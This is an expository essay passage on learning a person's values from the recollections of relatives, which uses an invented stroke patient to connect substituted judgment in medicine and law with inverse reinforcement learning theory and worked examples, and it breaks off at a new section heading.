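# Learning a person's values from the recollections of people who loved them

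## What it means to learn someone's values from people who loved them

When someone dies or can no longer communicate, other people often still need to know what mattered to them. Doctors need it to choose a treatment, and judges need it to settle a dispute about care or property. They usually ask relatives, partners and close friends, who describe the person from memory. The doctor or judge, who may never have met the person, then draws conclusions from these descriptions. Law, medicine, psychology and machine learning each have a literature on part of this process.

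Ruth, an invented example, is a 78-year-old retired bookkeeper. A stroke three weeks ago left her unable to speak or to follow what others say, and she had written no instructions. Now she has pneumonia, and a doctor who never met her before the stroke must decide whether to put her on a ventilator. If she survives, she will probably spend the rest of her life in a nursing home. The doctor asks three people about her. Her husband calls her a fighter, because she was walking to the shops again within a month of a hip operation at 74. Her daughter says Ruth could not bear being looked after, and once came out of a friend's nursing home saying she would rather be dead. Her brother says that family came before everything for Ruth, and that she nursed their mother at home for six years.

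All three may be right about Ruth, but the doctor still does not know what to do about the ventilator, partly because they have described her values and the decision depends on her preferences. Ruth's values are what she cares about in general and over time, such as independence or family. Her preferences are what she would choose between particular options, such as a ventilator or comfort care alone. Scharfbillig, Cieciuch and Davidov (2024), in *One and the same?*, describe a similar difference between two research traditions. Psychologists treat values as broad goals that a person holds across situations and has to apply anew in each one. Economists infer preferences from choices. When the three researchers measured both in 212 people in Poland and 127 students in Germany, values and preferences were related in the ways theory predicts, but only weakly or moderately. The economic preferences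 they measured were general tendencies, such as risk-taking and altruism, rather than specific choices like the one about the ventilator. Even so, the result is a reason to be careful about inferring a person's preferences directly from her values, or her values from her preferences.

The husband, daughter and brother are informants, people who knew Ruth and describe her. The doctor is the learner, who draws conclusions from what they say. In another hospital, or under another law, the husband might make the decision himself, and he would then be Ruth's surrogate, an informant who also decides. Real families disagree much as Ruth's does. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* opens with a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She had left no directive, and her husband and her parents strongly disagreed about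 whether she would have wanted artificial feeding to continue.

### From what Ruth valued to what the doctor concludes

Error can enter at every step between Ruth's values and the doctor's conclusion. Ruth acted partly because of what she valued. An informant saw some of what she did, remembered some of what they saw, and chose to tell the doctor some of what they remembered. The doctor then drew a conclusion from what the informant said.

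People do not always act on what they value. Ruth's brother takes her six years of nursing as proof of devotion, but Ruth once told her daughter that she would have found their mother a good home if the family had had the money. Fear, habit, haste and mistakes can also make people act in ways that don't reflect their values.

None of Ruth's relatives has seen her whole life, either. The husband met her when she was 29. The brother moved away decades ago and has seen her mostly at holidays, and the daughter was a child when her grandmother lived with the family. If Ruth behaved differently with each of them, each has an honest but lopsided sample of her conduct. They also forget some of what they saw, perhaps unevenly. A relative can remember one dramatic remark outside a nursing home and forget a hundred afternoons when Ruth accepted help without complaint.

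People choose which stories to tell about someone they love. A husband who badly wants Ruth to live can argue for the ventilator using only true stories, by leaving out the others. This selective telling is harder to catch than lying because every statement in it is true. He may also project, filling a gap in his knowledge with his own wishes. He might suppose that Ruth would want the ventilator because he would. The doctor can project too, and can misread an honest report. "Fighter" might mean that Ruth wanted to live no matter what, or that she fought against depending on anyone, and the two readings would lead to opposite decisions.

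David Funder's Realistic Accuracy Model, which is well known in psychology, describes the earlier steps. According to the summary in *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, an accurate impression requires that the observed person give off relevant cues and make them available to the perceiver, who must detect them and use them correctly. The model covers judgments of a person the perceiver can observe, and it has no step for remembering that person or describing them to someone else. Both steps matter a great deal when the observer and the learner are different people.

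Errors that tend in one direction do more harm than random errors, because asking more people does not average them out. Suppose we could score how much Ruth valued independence from 0 to 10, and the true score was 6. Informants with random errors might answer 4, 6 and 8. Their average is correct, and with more informants it would tend to stay close to the truth. Now suppose that all three admire self-reliance and each adds 2 points without noticing. They answer 6, 8 and 10, which average 8, and adding thirty more relatives who share that admiration would leave the average near 8. The doctor cannot detect this bias from the answers, because the spread between them is the same as before. Relatives who have told one another the same stories for years may also share their random errors, in which case three of them provide less information than three independent witnesses.

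If the learner knows the direction and size of a bias, it can subtract it. But someone first has to measure the bias in cases where the truth is available for comparison.

### Why anyone asks the family

Testimony can go wrong in many ways, but a learner often has little else to go on. Most people write no advance directive (a document that sets out which treatments they would accept), and a directive may not cover the situation that arises. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* cites US figures in which at least 70% of deaths in intensive care follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, while only about 5% of patients can make that decision themselves.

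Informants also saw decades of Ruth's conduct and heard her reasons, which a record of her choices would lack. In *Clarifying substituted judgement*, Phillips and Wendler (2014) show why reasons matter with the example of a patient who always refused injections and now, unconscious, needs intravenous antibiotics. Her refusals are good grounds for withholding the drug if she refused because her religion held the body to be inviolable, but not if she refused out of a fear that she thought baseless and wished she could overcome. Her history of refusals would look the same on paper either way, so only someone who had talked to her about it could say which reason was hers.

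Regret is the same sort of evidence. Phillips and Wendler describe a man who loved his family but, under the stress of medical decisions, grew angry and ignored their interests. He apologised afterwards every time, and his apologies are evidence that he cared about those interests even though he had ignored them. Similarly, Ruth refused all help after her hip operation, but a year later she told her husband that she was ashamed of how she had treated the people who offered it. The daughter's account of a woman who could not bear being looked after is therefore accurate about Ruth's behaviour but less reliable about what she valued.

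Outsiders can also correct self-description. Personality researchers often collect ratings from informants alongside the person's own. *Personality and Meat Consumption Among Romantic Partners in Daily Life* gives the usual rationale, which is that each source can make up for the other's weaknesses, and that comparing them separates how people think of themselves from the impression they make. This supports using informants as a second source, but Ruth's doctor has no other source.

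### Two attempts at the same task

Medicine and law approach the task through substituted judgment, the rule that a surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. Phillips and Wendler trace it to nineteenth-century English property cases, beginning with *Ex parte Whitbread* in 1815. Until then, courts could spend an incapacitated person's money only for that person's own benefit, so they could not help a relative in need even when the owner would plainly have wanted it. The new rule let them consider the owner's wishes. American courts applied it to medical treatment in the twentieth century. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, give the example of dialysis for a comatose patient, where the surrogate should try to work out what the patient would have decided in those circumstances. Relying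 on the people who know the patient best seems the likeliest way to get that decision right, though in tests surrogates predict patients' choices correctly only about 68% of the time. Phillips and Wendler would instead have surrogates promote the life the patient valued, and treat the imagined choice as a rule of thumb for finding it. In Ruth's case that means asking the informants about her values and accepting that more than one decision may fit them.

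Computer scientists infer values from behaviour using inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a formal statement of how much each outcome is worth, and searches for behaviour that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a demonstrator's choices, assumes that they serve the demonstrator's ends reasonably well, and looks for a reward function that would explain them. The learner can then use that function to predict choices in situations the demonstrator never faced. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application, in which researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic,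 distance, hills, safety and scenery. They also stress the basic difficulty that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Ruth's six years of nursing, for example, could be explained by devotion or by a shortage of money.

Both approaches use a person's life to infer what they wanted from it. A surrogate does this informally, drawing on reasons and regrets without spelling out how the evidence leads to the answer. Inverse reinforcement learning makes the inference explicit, but in its standard form the learner watches the demonstrator directly. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) discusses extensions for a learner whose perception is inaccurate or incomplete. Those are closer to the situation of Ruth's doctor, who knows her conduct only from three other people's accounts. But Ruth's husband, unlike a faulty sensor, has a stake in the decision.

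### Checking the answer

Once the doctor reaches a conclusion, there is no good way to find out whether it is correct, for reasons that Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) give in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. There may be no record of what the patient thought about the question. She cannot confirm the answer now, and she never will if she dies or does not regain capacity. If she does recover, what she tells the doctor may differ from what she would have said before the illness, because the illness may have changed her. Earp and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from incapacity itself, and that no choice of rule, tool or decision-maker removes it.

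The same problem arises with the checks psychologists use on judgments of character. *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions* lists three: agreement with the person's own view, agreement among informants, and success in predicting what the person does. It also endorses Funder's advice to gather as many of them as possible. Ruth can no longer give her own view or make choices that could test a prediction. That leaves agreement among informants, the one check that informants can easily pass when they all share a bias.

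Researchers get around this by testing informants on people who can still answer. Shalowitz and colleagues describe the usual design. A competent patient reads a hypothetical scenario, for instance that a stroke has left them in a coma and on a breathing machine with little hope of waking, and says whether they would want doctors to restart their heart if it stopped. The surrogate separately predicts the patient's answer, and the researchers count how often the two match. From this they can learn how often informants err and in which direction, which a learner needs to know to correct for bias.

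The design uses a competent person's answer about an imagined coma in place of what that person would want in a real one, and a relative's answers to a questionnaire in place of the decisions they would make at a bedside. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that using questionnaires makes surrogates look better than they are, since stress and grief probably impair judgment in real cases. To partly address the reliance on imagined comas, Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity and comparing predictions with the preferences those people state shortly beforehand and, where possible, after recovery. They present this as the best approximation available.

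Even a competent person's own answer is an imperfect standard, because it can change. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies that asked seriously ill patients about end-of-life care at least twice. In 10 of them, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. Among the better studies, each additional round of questions was associated with a rise of about 7 percentage points in the share who changed. This measure somewhat exaggerates the drift, because it counts a patient as unstable after a single change, and each extra round is another chance to answer inconsistently. But answers also shifted as patients' health, mood and understanding of their prognosis changed, and those are real changes in the circumstances of the choice.

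Broad values seem to be more stable than the wish for a longer life. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, researchers asked frail older people up to three times over 24 weeks how important six things were to them. Ratings for extending life stayed stable in 61% of participants, while ratings for the other five, which included remaining independent, being comfortable and supporting those close to them, stayed stable in 80% or more. But Murali and colleagues found no difference in stability between patients' goals and their specific preferences. The two findings may be compatible, because the goals in their review were medical ones, such as extending life or reducing pain, and extending life was the least stable item in the smaller study. If so, the daughter's evidence about Ruth's independence may remain accurate for longer than anything Ruth said about ventilators.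 However, this is one small study, whose participants could still answer for themselves.

*Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* cites research suggesting that treatment choices are less stable when the person has not recorded them in an advance directive. Past remarks may therefore be the least reliable guide for patients like Ruth, who wrote nothing down and so depend on informants.

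Different ways of asking the same person also give different answers. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2022) had 106 psychology students in New Zealand write about a positive experience and a great challenge in their lives, and scored the stories by counting words linked to particular values. The scores correlated only weakly with the students' own ratings of their values, averaging 0.07, and 0.12 in a second study with 152 people, where 1 is a perfect match. Counting words is a crude method and surely accounts for some of the gap. The stories also gave more prominence to achievement than the ratings did, as one might expect when one of the two prompts asked for a challenge. If a doctor asks an informant for a telling story about Ruth, the informant may well also choose a challenge she faced.

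All this limits how accurate any informant can be. If Ruth would have accepted a ventilator in June and refused it in December, a husband who faithfully reports the June answer will count as wrong in a study that asks her in December. The date of a story also matters. Phillips and Wendler argue that a surrogate should go by the values a patient held when last competent, and should disregard any the patient is known to have given up. Ruth's brother is describing her in her forties, so some of the values he reports may be ones she later gave up.

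## Theory: inferring what a person wants from flawed choices

Suppose Ruth's doctor could watch a complete recording of her life up to the stroke instead of relying on informants. He would know everything she did, but he would still have to work out what she wanted. Inverse reinforcement learning addresses this problem. The doctor's real problem is harder because informants add a second source of error.

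Ruth never faced a decision about a ventilator, so he could not simply extend a pattern from her past choices. Rawat and Rust describe an economic case with the same difficulty. Denmark had taxed new cars heavily for so long that past data showed little about what a lower tax would do. Economists instead estimated Danish drivers' preferences from the cars they bought and sold under the high tax, then used those preferences to predict their behaviour under other taxes.

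### From choices to a reward function

The standard formulation treats a life as a series of decisions. At each step the person is in a state *s* and takes an action *a*, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. The reward function *R*(*s*, *a*) measures how much the person values taking that action in that state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of a reward for each step it lies in the future. The person's policy, π, specifies what they do in each state. The learner observes the policy, or a sample of the behaviour it produces, and tries to infer the reward function.

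In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out the full set of reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal. The set is large and always includes the function that is zero everywhere, since any behaviour is optimal if all outcomes are equally good. To choose among the candidates, they suggested rules of thumb, such as taking the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. The function chosen this way may not be the person's own. Observing more of the same behaviour does not solve the problem, because, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward function.

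Most later work drops the assumption that people always choose the best option. It uses the noisy-rational model, in which better options are more likely but never certain:

P(*a* | *s*) = exp(β × *Q*(*s*, *a*)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × *Q*(*s*, *b*)) over every available action *b*

Here P(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the person takes action *a* in state *s*. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total value to the person of taking that action now and choosing well afterwards, with later rewards discounted. Exp raises e, about 2.718, to the given power, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. β measures how reliably the person picks what is best for them. When β is 0 they choose at random, and as β grows the chance of a mistake approaches zero.

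As Rawat and Rust explain, economists derived the same formula by assuming that the person always picks the best option but responds to circumstances the observer cannot see, so the choices only look random. Both interpretations fit the same data. If Ruth's choices look erratic, she may have been careless, or she may have known something the doctor does not.

### Ruth's weekends

Say that Ruth spent each weekend either visiting relatives (A) or at home by herself (B), and that she chose the visit 80% of the time. With two options, the formula rearranges to give the difference in value between them, which economists call the utility gap:

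gap = (1 ÷ β) × ln(P(A) ÷ P(B))

If β is 1, the gap is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.39 in favour of visiting. If β is 2, the gap given the same weekends is about 0.69. The choices determine only β multiplied by the gap, so a learner needs to get β from another source to work out the gap.

Now suppose that Ruth made 30% of these choices to please her husband, who always wanted to visit. Out of every 100 weekends, 30 were visits for his sake, and in the other 70 she visited 50 times and stayed at home 20 times. Her own rate of visiting was therefore 50 ÷ 70, or about 71%, and the gap falls to ln 2.5, about 0.92. A learner who didn't know about the husband's influence would have overstated her preference by about half.

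The correction is simple once the learner has the figure of 30%, but a record of where Ruth spent her weekends does not contain it. Other figures fit the record just as well:

| Share of choices made to please the husband | Ruth's own rate of visiting | Utility gap (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 30% | 71% | 0.92 |
| 60% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 33% | −0.69 |

In the last row, Ruth prefers to be at home. Under all four rows, she would visit relatives on 80% of weekends, so watching more weekends would not help the learner choose between them.

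### Why behaviour does not separate wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general this problem is. They describe a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner turns wants into conduct and includes skill, habit and every kind of bias, so that *p*(*R*) = π, the person's policy. Even a perfectly known policy is compatible with every reward function, because one permissible planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy.

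Suppose, to keep things simple, that Ruth visits her relatives every weekend. Three accounts of her explain this equally well:

| What Ruth wants | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| To see her relatives (*R*) | Takes the option she values most | Visits |
| To avoid her relatives (−*R*) | Takes the option she values least | Visits |
| Neither (0) | Follows a fixed habit | Visits |

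These accounts disagree completely about what would be good for her. Observing Ruth in new situations does not help distinguish them, because the two reversals in the second account cancel out in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with milder ambiguities. Some don't matter, such as whether every number in a reward function is doubled, and others can be resolved by watching someone who chooses optimally in enough different environments. They also show that if a learner cannot rule out any reward function, then whatever it does on the person's behalf, the loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible loss.

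Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation that fits, the usual remedy in science, does not solve this problem, even though the second account looks contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. A program can produce Ruth's policy by applying any planner that fits her to its reward function, so no such pair can be much shorter than a description of the policy itself. The habit account is barely longer than that description, since it adds only an instruction to ignore rewards. The perverse account is about as short as the sensible one, because a program can convert one into the other by adding two minus signs.

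They also argue that the sensible account is probably longer than the habit account, because it must specify where Ruth goes wrong and by how much. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of someone's planner would need many such details. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the rest depends on the programming language. A language designed for the purpose could make the sensible account the shortest, but its designer would already have to know which account was sensible.

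Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people tend to want and how they tend to err that observation alone cannot supply. People judge one another's motives all the time and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. Nearly everyone would grant, for example, that people don't spend forty years doing the opposite of what they want. This assumption rules out the perverse Ruth. It does much less to rule out the habit account, and nothing to rule out the possibility that she visited relatives to please her husband, since there is nothing perverse about that. In practice, then, these everyday explanations are a bigger problem for the doctor than the perverse one.

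The argument also applies to Ruth's own words, because speaking is behaviour too. The shame she expressed at how she treated the people who offered help after her hip operation is evidence of her values only if expressions of shame are usually sincere. Most people would accept that assumption, and the doctor should too, but he supplies it himself rather than learning it from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgments of their own values can shift with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

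### Writing known biases into the model

Researchers had already begun to supply assumptions of this kind. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models people who hold false beliefs or whose priorities change as a temptation gets closer. One example is someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A noisy-rational learner could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

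They modeled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* sets how steeply the value falls with delay. With *k* = 1 and steps of one day, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 today. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, then changes their mind when the thirtieth day arrives and takes the $100. A sophisticated planner foresees this change and may arrange things to prevent it, while a naive planner does not foresee it.

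The test case was a small street map with doughnut shops and a vegetarian café. A naive walker who prefers the café takes the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and gives in to temptation. A sophisticated walker with the same tastes takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Evans and colleagues wrote a program that calculated the probability of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discount rates and noise, given the walks it observed. In one test, the walker went to a doughnut shop twice and to the café once, by the long route. The program assigned a 59% probability to the walker preferring the café, because the detour is best explained as a way to avoid temptation. Without hyperbolic discounting, the same method inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the trip to the café as noise.

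Evans and colleagues then asked 50 people to judge the same three walks, and 54% chose the café. This is weak support, because the reported margin of plus or minus 7 points includes an even split. Their other experiments are more convincing. In one, 120 people were first shown the walker going to the café on earlier days, and they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the later walks. In another, people without that background wrote their own explanations, and the three most common types were the three that the program rated highest. But if everyone misjudges temptation in the same way, a program that matches their judgments is wrong too. Evans and colleagues name finding a better standard than agreement with human judges as a priority.

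Still, the method shows how a rare choice can outweigh a common one. If Ruth sometimes booked a weekend course months ahead to have an excuse not to visit, those few bookings might be better evidence of what she wanted than all the visits.

### Learning the bias from data

A modeller can include only biases that someone has already described, and can easily choose the wrong one. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learning algorithm that attributed the missed deadline to impulsiveness might infer that the student enjoys writing all night.

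Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from the demonstrations. Armstrong and Mindermann's result rules this out without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. They then tried two additional assumptions separately. The first was that the demonstrator was close to optimal. The second was that the learner knew what the demonstrator wanted in some of the tasks, which let it learn how the demonstrator went wrong in those and use that to interpret the rest.

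They tested both versions on twelve simulated demonstrators moving around 14-by-14 grids. One demonstrator was optimal and five had a systematic bias, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. The other six were versions of these that also made random errors. A neural network served as the planner. The score was the percentage of the maximum reward that a learner could earn by acting on the reward function it had inferred.

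| What the learner assumed | Average score |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| The demonstrator is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Planner learned, demonstrator close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Planner learned, some goals known | 89.5% |

When the network had to learn the planner and the rewards together, without starting from near-optimal behaviour, the score fell to 2.6%. This is roughly what we would expect from the impossibility result.

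Shah and colleagues were nevertheless cautious about their method, because a neural network only approximates planning. With the optimal demonstrator, exact calculation scored 98.1%, while the learned planners scored about 87%. They concluded that the approximation hurt performance more than learning the bias helped. Their full results are more favorable to learning. Across all twelve demonstrators, the exact method averaged only 71.9%, because it scored below 9% on two of those that made random errors. Exact planning was better mainly when demonstrators made no such errors, but real people make them often.

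The version with known goals is more useful for Ruth's doctor because it measures her errors in cases where what she wanted is known. But it relies on her making the same errors everywhere. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may well have different biases in different tasks. For example, Ruth may have given in to her husband about weekends but never about her health.

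### When a bias helps the learner

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that irrationality can reveal what a person wants as well as hide it. They started from the equation a perfectly rational agent uses to value its options and changed one part at a time to model people who were short-sighted, optimistic, averse to losses and so on. They then simulated these people's behaviour and calculated how much a learner could infer from it about what they wanted.

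When the learner knew the bias, every type except one modelled on loss aversion could, at the right strength, make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did. A driving simulation shows why. The learner had to work out which of four reward functions a driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars in much the same way under all four, so the learner found out almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and otherwise merged. That difference gave the learner about half of the information it needed to identify the reward function.

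Similarly, the learner can measure how much more Ruth valued visiting her relatives than staying at home because she stayed at home on 20% of weekends. If she had visited them every weekend, the learner could not have told a slight preference from an overwhelming one.

But the learner has to model the bias at least approximately. When Chan and colleagues had the learner treat a systematically biased person as noisily rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. In Ruth's case, that would mean the doctor did worse by studying her life than by going on what patients like her usually want. But in many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. So did a learner that knew the person was short-sighted but modelled the short-sightedness in the wrong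 way.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, were more optimistic about the noisy-rational model. They estimated β for each person by giving them a known goal and seeing how well they pursued it. Fitting β this way improved inference even when people's errors were systematic. Chan and colleagues had fixed β at 10 in their comparison on random test problems, so some of the damage they found may have come from overestimating how rational the person was, as well as from assuming the wrong type of bias.

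Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it, so they advise a low guess when β is uncertain. Suppose Ruth prefers visiting by a gap of 1 and stays at home one weekend by mistake. With β = 1, that choice has a probability of 27% under the model, and the learner can treat it as a slip. With β = 5, the probability is 0.7%, and the learner will treat the choice as strong evidence that she prefers to stay at home.

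### How wrong a model can be

These experiments covered particular biases in small artificial worlds. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied more generally which errors in the model of the person still let a learner draw correct conclusions about what the person wants, given unlimited data. If the learner assumes that the person is optimal, any error in that assumption can lead to wrong conclusions. A learner that uses the noisy-rational model with the wrong β will still rank every possible policy correctly, but this holds for no other error in the model. If the learner only needs to find the person's best policy, the noisy-rational model works for anyone who takes the best action more often than any other.

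Ghosal and colleagues studied learners that had seen only a few choices, so their warning about β doesn't contradict this. With enough data, a wrong β only stretches or shrinks the reward function, just as Ruth's gap went from 1.39 to 0.69 while visiting stayed ahead. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an upper limit on the harm from a wrong β. The limit grows with the square of the error, so it is four times as high for a 20% error as for a 10% error.

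The husband's influence causes a different kind of error. Once he accounts for more than 60% of the choices, the option Ruth takes most often is no longer the one she prefers, and neither of Skalse and Abate's guarantees applies.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) later measured how large the resulting errors can be. It rates the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically and 0.5 means that they are almost unrelated. For the standard models, any error in the discount factor or in the learner's picture of how actions lead to outcomes, however small, can lead to a distance of about 0.5.

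A tiny error in the discount factor γ can matter a great deal. Suppose the learner believes that γ is 0.95 per day. It could add to Ruth's reward function a bonus of 950 for arriving at her brother's house and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving the next day. At that discount factor, the penalty is worth 950 on the day she arrives, so the two cancel and her behaviour gives no reason to reject them. If her true discount factor is 0.96, the penalty is worth 960 and each visit lowers her total reward by 10. The learner could equally have added a bonus of 950,000 and a penalty of 1,000,000. Each visit would then lower her total reward by 10,000, which would outweigh everything she really cares about.

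Skalse and Abate regard their results as a serious challenge to using inverse reinforcement learning to find out what people want. But the theorems concern the worst case. They rule out a guarantee without showing that typical errors are this large. In the simulations by Chan and colleagues, moderately wrong models often worked fairly well. A learner can also exclude reward functions with million-unit loans in them, and Skalse and Abate accept that such restrictions might help, as long as they don't exclude the true reward function.

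### Recent work

If a learner's model of how a person chooses is wrong, nothing in the calculation shows it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows formally that the calculation still yields a well-defined reward function in that case, but the function may not be the person's own. For example, the formula for Ruth's weekends gives 1.39 whether or not she spent them that way to please a husband.

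Two papers respond by assuming less about the person, though neither removes the underlying ambiguity. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) keeps the reward function the same but lets β differ between a person's first demonstrations and later, targeted ones, because people attend to different things in each. A learner could likewise trust the choices Ruth thought about for weeks more than those she made in a hurry. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a person's policy is fixed, and tries to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning how to satisfy them. Ruth's choices in the first years of her marriage may have been attempts to learn how to satisfy hers.

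Another response is to give a range of answers. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions remain possible when an observer cannot fully determine how an agent pictures the world. The same approach works for Ruth's weekends. If her husband accounted for between 20% and 40% of the choices, the utility gap lies between 1.10 and 0.69. The learner would then know that she preferred to visit, but not exactly how strongly. The 20% and 40% would have to come from someone who knew the marriage, because they cannot be worked out from the record of her weekends.

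## Theory: what changes when a witness reports the choices

Ruth's informants have already decided what her choices meant, and they also decide what to tell the doctor. A model of testimony therefore has to describe both how informants interpret a person and how they choose what to say.

### The informant as an interpreter

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people understand one another by assuming that others pursue their goals fairly efficiently, and then working backwards from actions to goals. The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

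P(goal | actions, setting) ∝ P(actions | goal, setting) × P(goal | setting)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right comes from the noisy-rational model. The second is the observer's prior, which is how likely the observer thought each goal was before seeing any actions.

In one experiment, 16 people watched a dot cross a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. A model in which the dot could change its goal predicted their average ratings with a correlation of 0.97, against 0.82 for a model with one fixed goal. In another experiment, 16 people saw the whole path first and then judged where the dot had been heading at an earlier point. The correlations were 0.95 for the changing-goal model and 0.57 for the fixed-goal model. The changing-goal model best fitted these judgments made afterwards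 with an assumed 65% chance that the goal changed at each step, compared with 25% for judgments made while watching.

Relatives also know how the behaviour they recall turned out, so they may be quick to explain an awkward episode by saying that Ruth changed her mind. But Baker and colleagues suggest that their task may have encouraged such explanations. The path also stayed on the screen, so participants didn't have to remember it. A crude rule that the dot is heading wherever it last moved did nearly as well as their best model, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.91.

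Two honest informants can see the same act and reach opposite conclusions because they start from different priors. Suppose Ruth once gave up a holiday to look after a sick cousin. A woman who put family first would do this 70% of the time, and one who did not would do it 40% of the time. The episode multiplies the odds that Ruth put family first by 0.7 ÷ 0.4, or 1.75. Her brother already thought this 80% likely, which is odds of 4 to 1, so he ends at 7 to 1, or 88%. A colleague who thought it 30% likely ends at 43%. The doctor, starting from 50%, would reach 64% if he heard about the holiday itself.

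If the doctor hears only the conclusions, he may think that the brother and the colleague disagree about what Ruth did. He may also count some evidence twice, because the brother's 80% may come from stories that the doctor will hear later from someone else. Asking for episodes avoids both problems. But the brother's prior may reflect decades of small observations that he can no longer list, and the doctor loses those if he sets the brother's opinion aside.

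### A statement as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed how a robot can treat almost anything a person does to guide it as a choice from a set of options. Someone who switches the robot off could have left it running. With language, the options are the other things the speaker could have said. A robot can obey the instruction "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but a person who wanted it to stand still would have told it to. The noisy-rational formula gives the probability of each statement when the statement's value to the speaker replaces *Q*(*s*, *a*).

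In their setting, speakers describe what they themselves want. Ruth's relatives describe someone else, and accuracy is only one of their aims. They may also speak well of her out of affection, or try to console one another. A model of testimony can give each aim a weight and add them up:

value of a statement = accuracy + affection + consolation

Only accuracy depends on what Ruth was really like. The other two terms affect what people say without telling the learner anything about her.

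Suppose the husband can say either "family came first" or "independence came first", that an accurate statement is worth 2 points to him and an inaccurate one is worth 0, and that β is 1. He then makes the accurate statement with probability e² ÷ (e² + 1), or 88%. A doctor who initially thought the two statements equally likely to be true should be 88% confident in whichever one the husband makes.

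Now suppose the daughter and the brother are in the room, and saying "family came first" is worth another 2 points because it comforts them. If family did come first, this statement scores 4 and the other scores 0, so the husband says it 98% of the time. If independence came first, both statements score 2, so he is equally likely to make either.

| What the husband says | Doctor's confidence in it if the husband only wants to be accurate | Doctor's confidence in it if he also wants to console |
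|---|---|---|
| "Family came first" | 88% | 66% |
| "Independence came first" | 88% | 97% |

The husband's wish to console makes a welcome statement weaker evidence and an unwelcome one stronger. To allow for this, the doctor has to know roughly how much consolation matters to the husband, and the doctor cannot learn that from the statement.

Jeon and colleagues add that the kind of feedback a person gives is also a choice. If the doctor asks whether Ruth would accept a ventilator, and her husband answers with the story of her hip operation, the doctor can consider why he told a story. Perhaps the husband does not know, or does not want the decision to rest on his word. Such inferences are risky because they depend on guessing what else the speaker considered saying, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the learner's conclusions worse.

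### Five true stories

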